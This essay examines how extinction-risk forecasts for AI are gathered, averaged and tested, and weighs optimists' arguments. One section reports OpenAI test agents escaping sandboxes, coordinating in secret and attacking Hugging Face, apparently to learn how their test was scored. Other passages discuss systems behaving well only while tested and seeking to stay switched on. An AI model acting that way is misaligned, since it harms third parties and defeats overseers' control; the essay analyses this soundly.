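The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the examples or the format had the larger effect. It also doesn't show which answer is better. People who write 5% may only mean "unlikely", and those who have just read about lightning may pick a number to match it. But the experiment does show that many people have no settled estimate of the probability of extinction.

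Rounding can distort estimates of small risks because people tend to answer in whole percentages, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Somebody who thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 can round down to 0%, which means impossible, or up to 1%, which is a hundred times their actual estimate. Rounding hardly matters in the middle of the scale, where the difference between 47.3% and 47% has no practical effect.

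AI Impacts does not think the researchers' 5% also stands for a much smaller risk. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many researchers gave answers well above 5%, and it would be odd if an answer of 50% stood for a tiny risk. If reflection corrects the error, it should lower the numbers, but people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than people who had not.

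The first two arguments are convincing. The last is less so, because people who already believe the risk is high have more reason to spend time thinking about it. AI researchers might still give lower answers if they first saw a list of rare events, but the experiment tested only the public, and researchers' quantitative training should protect them to some extent.

Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers should be tiny fractions of a percent. She is right that correcting them would leave the median unchanged and the mean almost unchanged, but it could greatly change the result under another common method of averaging probabilities.

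### Three averages of the same answers

Professional writers can confuse the median with the mean. The 5% in the 2023 survey was the median, but IFLScience, a popular science site, called it the "mean prediction". The mean was more than three times as high.

Suppose five experts give the probabilities 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 60%. The *median* is the middle answer when they stand in order, so it is 10%. The *arithmetic mean* is the sum divided by the number of experts:

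(0.1 + 1 + 10 + 25 + 60) / 5 = 19.2%.

The *geometric mean of odds* takes more work. First turn each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p). Then multiply the n odds together and take the nth root:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The last step converts the result, G, back into a probability, G / (1 + G). Here the five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111, 0.333 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.00000056, and its fifth root, G, is 0.056, which gives a probability of 5.3%.

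So the same five experts can support a headline of 5%, 10% or 19%, without anyone making a mistake in the arithmetic. Changing a single answer shows why:

| Change to the five answers | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 19.2% | 5.3% |
| Lowest answer becomes 0.0001% | 10% | 19.2% | 1.4% |
| Lowest answer becomes 0% | 10% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Highest answer becomes 99% | 10% | 27.0% | 11.5% |

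The median depends only on the order of the answers, which protects it from careless or extreme ones. That is a good reason for AI Impacts to use it in its headlines. It is also easy to interpret, because at least half of the respondents gave that number or more. But it ignores how far above or below it the other answers are, so the expert who said 60% could have said 11% without changing it.

The arithmetic mean is the right average if you think one of the experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. AI Impacts averages this way for its timelines. It fits a curve to each researcher's answers, showing how the chance of a milestone rises over time, and takes the mean of the curves. For rare disasters, the high answers largely determine the mean. The 60% answer contributes 12 of the 19.2 percentage points, and changing the most sceptical expert's answer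 from one in a thousand to one in a million would barely affect the total.

The geometric mean of odds does reflect that difference. It suits someone who sees the answers as noisy estimates of the same quantity and thinks that odds ten times too high are about as likely as odds ten times too low. The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla has argued for using it.

The geometric mean of the odds also changes consistently with the experts' estimates when new evidence appears. If a discovery doubles every expert's odds of disaster, the geometric mean doubles too. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities in the example would rise from 19.2% to 27.1%, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

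Its weakness is that a single answer of 0% makes the average 0%, whatever everyone else answered. An answer of 100% causes the opposite problem, because its odds are infinite. Analysts can replace a zero with a small number, but the average depends on which number they choose. In the table, choosing 0.0001% instead of 0.1% reduces the average from 5.3% to 1.4%. Whole-number answers cause the most trouble here, since nobody knows whether a researcher who wrote 0% meant one in a thousand, one in a billion or impossible.

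The answers to the December 2024 survey are spread around their median of 10% much as in the example. Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The odds at 1% are one-eleventh of the odds at 10%, while the odds at 25% are only three times as high. The geometric mean of odds would therefore probably be below 10%, but how far below depends on the smallest answers, which people find hardest to express.

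Which of the three averages to use depends on the purpose. A reporter who wants to describe a typical researcher should use the median. For someone deciding what to believe, the choice between 5.3% and 19.2% depends on how they think the experts' errors arise.

Averaging can cancel errors that differ from person to person. Sandkühler and colleagues use this point to defend pooling many unreliable forecasts, but they accept that wording effects count against the accuracy of the pooled figure. If asking for a percentage leads nearly everyone to answer too high, surveying another thousand people in the same way will produce a more precise average that is still too high.

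## Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe can be tested

Forecasters usually check whether their probabilities are too high by comparing them with what happens. Someone who gives each of 200 events a 10% chance should see about 20 of them happen, and if only four do, her 10% is too high. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and measuring it takes many forecasts. If a single event with a stated 10% chance doesn't happen, the forecast may have been exactly right or a thousand times too high, and that one case can't show which.

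Tournament organisers therefore ask each person many questions and score every answer. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, and the forecaster with the lowest average score wins.

Superforecasters are generalists who have done unusually well on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Those questions resembled earlier ones, and the forecasters learned the outcomes soon enough to correct their habits. Neither is true of human extinction, so someone who forecasts elections very well may have no particular skill at estimating the chance that AI kills everyone.

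### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the "1 in X" experiment, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI and other fields relevant to human survival. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and refined both in teams.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, it used reciprocal scoring for questions running past 2030. Participants also predict what the other participants will say, and earn more for predicting it well. The hope is that people who think hard will converge on the truth, so that participants trying to predict their answers will look for the truth too.

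The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000, which is slightly broader than the death of everyone. These were the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI:

| Event | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29 or 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
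| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts were a small and probably unusual group. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement long concerned about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

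The two groups then argued for four months and were offered money for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. In support of that explanation, the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

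Some participants blame the format for the lack of agreement. One recalled debating a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that people could ever work through such a complicated argument in comment threads. The tournament therefore doesn't prove that the disagreement can't be resolved, but it was a fairly serious attempt, since participants were paid to argue for four months.

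Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, favoured the sceptics. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. But superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small social circle who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, and Hadshar allows that this familiarity, rather than better judgement, may explain their scores.

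### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with those outcomes. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Three of the four AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

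The last column of the table is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis as under its rival. Here it is the probability the experts gave to what happened, divided by the probability the superforecasters gave it.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
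| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

A reader who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should, after the Olympiad result alone, have favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1. The four results are closer to one test than to four, because the same surge in language models lies behind all of them, so it would be a mistake to multiply their ratios to get about 65 to 1. Even if the results count as roughly one test, the superforecasters did worse on it than the experts.

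The superforecasters did better on other questions, so the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Experts had been more optimistic about green technology, for instance. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

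Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

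The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and found almost no relation between accuracy and views on any of the long-term risks. Skill at short-range questions may have no bearing on skill at forecasting extinction, or the 38 questions, some of them about hydrogen and carbon capture, may have been too few and too mixed to reveal a connection.

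### Capabilities and harm

Forecasting what AI will be able to do is a different skill from forecasting the damage it will cause. Capability forecasts can at least be scored in bulk. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 111 questions about AI progress commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. No comparable collection exists for AI disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, because no such disaster has happened.

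The superforecasters' mistakes about benchmarks count against their view of when a sufficiently powerful AI will arrive, but not against their view of what it would do. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the Olympiad could still be right that a machine able to win it poses little danger.

Superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at a median of 0.225%. When the institute told them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median rose to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. By their own answers, then, superforecasters who became convinced that AGI was coming by 2070 would raise their estimate only to about 1%, a sixth of the experts' figure. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what AGI would do, which no benchmark had tested.

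Part of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts was about how long the harm would take. With the same assumption about AGI but a deadline of 2200 instead of 2100, the superforecasters said 3% and the experts 7%, a much narrower gap.

### Ten years without a disaster

It is tempting to think that time will settle the argument. Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.4%. Ten years pass and humanity is still here. The 10% forecast gave that outcome a probability of 0.9, and the 0.4% forecast gave it a probability of 0.996. The likelihood ratio is

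0.996 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1.

After a decade of survival, a reader who first found the two forecasts equally credible should favour the lower one by 1.1 to 1 (about 52.5% to 47.5%). If both people repeated their forecasts every decade, it would take roughly 300 years of survival to favour the lower one by 20 to 1. Both groups in the tournament expect to survive the decade, so surviving it would do less to distinguish them than a single mathematics medal did in 2025.

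Survival is much stronger evidence against near-certainty. If someone had forecast a 99% chance within ten years, the likelihood ratio in favour of the 0.4% forecast would be about 100. But if nobody built superhuman AI in those ten years, survival would not count against Yudkowsky, because his near-certainty depends on somebody building it.

The opposite outcome would be much stronger evidence, favouring the 10% forecast by a likelihood ratio of 25, but no one would survive to evaluate it.

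### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe no weight. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) argues that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, reasoning from a reliable theory, or citing a good track record. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

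An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Proposed reference classes for AI include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

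Even an excellent reference class may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. If the trend line curved down very slightly beyond the data, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so there is no similar trend to extend.

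A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have records of thousands of small impacts and physics that relates an asteroid's energy to how often one that size arrives. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) describes another case, from 1942, when physicists working towards the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. No one has comparable equations for the behaviour of a superintelligence or of the governments and companies around it.

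The remaining basis for trusting a forecast is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if a forecaster with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would take her election record as a reason to believe her. They also think that scoring forecasts can't identify someone who exaggerates small risks.

Their example has two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor of ε = 0.01 affects only 1% of questions. It worsens the Brier score on those questions by on the order of ε², and the overall average by about ε³, or one part in a million. Random variation in an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it takes about 1/ε⁶ questions, or a trillion,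 to show reliably which forecaster is better. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it still takes around a hundred million.

Those numbers depend on a set-up in which the two people answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. A tester could instead ask only about rare events. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, the chance of that result by her own estimates would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be fair to suspect her of exaggerating. Testers can therefore detect exaggeration of small risks in subjects with hundreds of rare events. The alien example is the stronger argument, because a forecaster who passed this test on floods and coups could still be hopeless at forecasting AI.

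Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026 under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they call today's estimates "no more rigorous than the ones from 2024". They approve of numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, but they want people who receive these probabilities, especially policymakers, to know that no validated method produced them.

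Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, has since reached a similar view. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him as saying that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, also acknowledge limits on how well skilled forecasters can predict unprecedented events.

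### Low estimates are unreliable too

People who defend numerical forecasts reply that those who refuse to give a number are still judging how likely a catastrophe is. Words such as "negligible" and "unlikely" also express probabilities, but so vaguely that two readers can take them to mean very different things. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and it isn't based on a reference class or tested theory either.

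Forecasters also think it is useful to track how estimates change. In mid-December 2021, the average forecast on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Someone following those figures would have been better prepared than someone reading contradictory headlines. The example is persuasive for wars, which have many precedents and where forecasts can soon be checked. If an estimate of extinction risk rises from 5% to 10%, the change might reflect new evidence or a new mood, and there will be no comparable event to show which.

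A better reply, which a reader made in a comment on the 2024 essay, is that if the forecasts are as weak as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, nobody can be sure that the risk is small. The superforecasters' 0.38% rests on the same kind of guesswork as the experts' 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who wanted to use such estimates should prefer the superforecasters', since earlier research had found that specialists forecast less well. But a year later, the institute's results showed that the two groups were similarly accurate overall and that the specialists were more accurate on AI, which removes most of the reason for that preference.

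Confident low estimates have gone wrong even in well-understood subjects. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was more likely to survive the later ones. People who multiply the probabilities of a long series of steps between today's AI and human extinction can make the same error and get an estimate that is far too low.

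titotal also describes an error that makes estimates too high. Asked about an eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years, an imaginary friend says that he knows nothing about volcanoes, so it would be arrogant to go below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Being ignorant of a subject is no reason to think an event in it has a one-in-twenty chance. For AI there is no scientific estimate to correct either kind of mistake.

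Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may underestimate the risk, but they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom because of it. That principle is about who has to justify a policy, and it gives no reason to believe that the true probability is low.

### Nearer events that could serve as tests

Some smaller, earlier events would at least be evidence about the assumptions behind these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Narayanan advises, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked them about major risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers.

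One question was whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median member of the public 35% and the median superforecaster 70%, so superforecasters are evidently not complacent about AI in general. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an event was going to happen, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16% to 18% chance within five years, so this forecast could be tested soon.

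A disaster of that size would show that AI can do serious damage. It would say much less about extinction, or about the panel's largest category of harm, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means over 800 million people. The median expert's estimates for an AI catastrophe on that scale depended heavily on the pace of progress:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
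|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% by 2100 for a catastrophe of the same size, with no condition about progress. The 2026 panel is a different group, so the two surveys can't show whether experts have changed their minds. But the fivefold gap between the risk estimates for slow and rapid progress by 2100 makes capability forecasts relevant to harm. By the end of 2030 everyone will be able to see which description of progress fits better, and an expert who gave 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid will be less uncertain about which estimate to use.

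The 2022 tournament also has a question of this kind, which asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 9%. If he does say so, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, it will be only about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour, so here too only the surprising result would be much evidence about which group forecasts better.

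Loss-of-control incidents can also count as evidence, provided that people say in advance how likely they think them. By Bayes' rule,

P(disaster | incident) = P(incident | disaster) × P(disaster) / P(incident).

By Bayes' rule, a serious incident can multiply someone's estimate of disaster by at most 1 / P(incident), because P(incident | disaster) can't exceed 1. If someone puts the risk of disaster at 0.4% and the chance of a serious incident at 5%, an incident can raise her estimate to at most 8%. Someone who starts at 10% and thinks an incident is 80% likely can go no higher than 12.5% after one happens, because she already expected it.

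Without forecasts, people tend to interpret an incident as confirming what they already thought. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable", yet describes the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a glimpse of the danger. The Los Angeles Times article treats such incidents as failures by the people who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. Both interpretations fit the facts, and neither writer said in advance what would count against their own.

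A deadline helps to test a forecast only if the forecast also gives a probability. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Dario Amodei raised the possibility in an essay of 12 September 2026 that AI agents acting together could seize much of the internet in the next six to 12 months through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. It will be clear by September 2027 whether this has happened, but if it hasn't, Amodei can fairly say that he only called it possible. If he had said 30%, an uneventful year would count slightly against him, and a series of such forecasts would show how good his judgement is.

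The panel's forecasts of cybercrime are easier to score. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the predictions are $46 billion and $70 billion. Comparing these forecasts with recorded losses can test whether experts can judge how AI capability leads to harm. However, fraud is very different from human extinction, and better reporting could raise the totals even if actual losses did not grow.

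Even a plainly worded forecasting question can be hard to resolve. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

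## The optimists' case and what the disagreement turns on

In an interview with the podcaster Ezra Klein, released on 23 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted that AI systems can slip out of control or pursue the wrong aims. He called both engineering problems, which companies can solve by isolating their systems, testing them thoroughly and holding back any that fail. According to 董's Chinese report on the interview, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, Huang's rule is that a company that thinks it has lost control should release nothing until it has regained it.

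Listeners can easily confuse three claims in reassurance of this kind: that today's models carry little risk of catastrophe, that people will be able to control far more capable models, and that AI's benefits outweigh whatever risk remains. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two, so it matters which of them an argument supports.

### Finding faults and fixing them

Many optimists reason from the history of other technologies. According to the French report *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, LeCun compares AI with aviation, which engineers made safe by improving aircraft step by step. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly expected society to make plenty of mistakes with AI but to learn and adapt quickly.

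Huang says Nvidia puts 80% of its research and development into verification, or checking that a chip does what it should. He thinks AI laboratories do roughly the opposite, putting about 80% of their effort into capability and 20% into safety evaluation, and that they should gradually reverse the ratio. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that he also supports outside auditors. Huang is therefore optimistic about what engineering can achieve, but much less so about what the laboratories are doing now.

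Trial and error works when people survive to learn from the errors. After a fatal air crash, investigators can examine the wreckage before the next design flies. If an AI system could permanently take control away from humans, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to fix it. Klein raised related problems in the interview recounted in *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026). Klein asked what happens if a laboratory can't tell whether its own system is safe, or if competition stops any company from slowing down, and whether ordinary software methods still work once AI systems are improving themselves. Huang answered that a laboratory unable to control its AI must close, but didn't address Klein's question of whether it would.

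A better reply from optimists is that dangerous systems won't arrive without warning. They expect weaker systems to fail first, in smaller ways, and engineers to learn from those failures. This is plausible if capabilities grow gradually and if the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. It is less plausible if a system can detect a test and behave well until it ends, because its makers would then learn little from watching it.

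Zuckerberg argues that companies will do the necessary work without a regulator or an industry-wide pause. In a post on X on 15 September, he wrote that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", because nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* reports that he also pointed to the risk of legal liability. He gave the example of Meta's model Muse, which the company delayed for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also backs independent evaluators and says Meta has committed most of its computing power to products for people instead of a race towards self-improving AI.

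The Muse delay is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back without being told to. But customers only punish faults they notice and that hurt them. They may be happy with an agent that harms a stranger while doing everything they ask. The stranger can sue, which is why liability matters, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody could sue after an extinction. The threat of lawsuits also doesn't always make a company careful enough to avoid them. Hindustan Times notes that Meta has recently faced several liability suits unrelated to AI.

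### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides cite the same event from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in sandboxes, environments that were supposed to be sealed off. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

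LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents. He told Forlini that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity and that the break-in was "totally preventable". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible. On this reading, the incident supports the case for finding faults and fixing them. The attack lasted three days and fell far short of a catastrophe, outside investigators worked out what had happened, and OpenAI now knows what to repair.

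Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own technical report in August, the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Engineers can only fix a fault they know about, so such delays matter. A week was soon enough in this case, but it might not be with agents that could do more damage in three days.

LeCun also said that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI had asked them to do well on a test, and nobody had asked them to break into another company. Safety researchers call it a failure of alignment when a system pursues its assigned goal by means its makers never intended. LeCun therefore describes the event much as they do, but he thinks a better sandbox is enough to fix the problem.

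Huang's rule against releasing unsafe products would not have helped, because the agents were still in testing. The rule would have to cover testing as well as release, and Huang's remark about closing laboratories suggests he might accept that.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to CBS News. More disclosures could mean that agents are misbehaving more often or that OpenAI has become better at noticing. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many agents OpenAI was running and how closely it was watching them over time. If incidents became rarer and milder while the agents became more capable, that would be good evidence for the optimists.

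### Whether AI can act without people

AI systems run on electricity, chips and cooling equipment that people supply. Optimists in the Los Angeles Times article argue that even the most powerful future AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, so the authorities could easily crack down on the most dangerous attempts.

But much of the physical world is already connected to computers. The same article describes fears that a superintelligent system could cut off water and power or take over missile launchers. An AI could also pay people to work for it or deceive them into doing so. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit focused on large-scale AI risks, told the paper that people are already giving up this advantage by handing AI more power as it takes over more of the work.

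The optimists can answer that none of this is enough for extinction. An AI that destroyed the power grid would cut off its own electricity. To outlast humanity, it would need machines that could run power stations, mine materials and make replacement chips without human help, and no such industry exists today. This is a strong argument against extinction by 2030. It is weaker against extinction later, because companies are trying to build much of that automation, and weaker still against permanent disempowerment, in which people might keep maintaining the power stations under an AI's orders.

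### Doomsdays that never came

Scribner reports that Huang told Klein the doomsayers' "track record is literally horrible". Other optimists point to past fears about nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K bug, which many people feared would crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. Huang's favourite example is Hinton's prediction that AI would put radiologists out of work. According to 董, Huang said he loves Hinton but hates his predictions, and that demand for radiologists has grown because AI lets hospitals handle more cases.

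The criticism of Hinton over radiologists is fair, because he made a checkable forecast and was wrong about how fast AI would replace these specialists. More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. Both groups in the 2022 tournament expected AI to improve at mathematics more slowly than it did.

Y2K is a poor example for the optimists. Programmers spent years correcting old software before the deadline because people had warned them. When a warning leads to action and nothing bad happens, the outcome doesn't show that the warning was mistaken.

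Anyone who looks back over past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, however dangerous the past was, because only survivors can look back. Even at face value, a run of false alarms is limited evidence against the next warning. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, for someone who starts with no idea of how often an event happens, puts the chance that it happens on the next occasion at 1/(n + 2) after n occasions without it. That chance is 1/22, or about 4.5%, after 20 false alarms, and about 1% after 100. The rule treats all alarms as alike, which they aren't, so these figures are not estimates of the risk from AI. They show only that a bad track record is a reason to discount the next warning, not that it is a reason to put the risk at 0%, as Huang does.

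### Whether present methods lead to superintelligence

LeCun thinks that making language models bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. If he is right, people who expect superintelligence within a few years are mistaken, and researchers have more time to make it safe. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate.

The first point is less reassuring because language models are not the only route. LeCun founded AMI Labs to pursue a different one, and if he succeeds, the question of control will return. Present methods have also gone further than many sceptics expected, and the Los Angeles Times reports that people already use AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. LeCun's supporters can reply that mathematics suits these systems unusually well, because a computer can often check a proof but not a plan for running a country. But Jakub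 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the systems of the next few years to drive more and more of their own development, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026). If that happens, language models might help to develop whatever method replaces them.

Safety researchers answer LeCun's second point with instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both make it more likely to reach the goal. Huang told Klein that AI is only software with an objective and has no will of its own. But a chess program has no will either, and it still protects its queen because losing the queen makes winning less likely. The argument for danger requires only that a system be good at pursuing the goal its makers gave it.

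Engineers can still give a system narrow tasks, limit what it can reach and switch it off between jobs. The disagreement is over whether such limits will hold as companies give agents longer and more open-ended work. They did not hold at Hugging Face, but LeCun considers those limits badly built.

### What delay would cost

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, has made this argument most bluntly. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he claims that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and likens this to murder. Officials instead stress competition with rivals. Donald Trump has warned that a slowdown could give China an edge, CBS News reports, and some industry leaders want the United States to control the most powerful models so that American values shape them. Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez,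 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the extinction warnings as a "doom loop" and thought that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms.

Andreessen is right that people die when a medicine arrives a year late, and those who call for a pause should count these deaths. They can also ask him to count the deaths that haste might cause, multiplied by the chance of disaster. His conclusion depends on an estimate of that chance, so his argument can't replace one.

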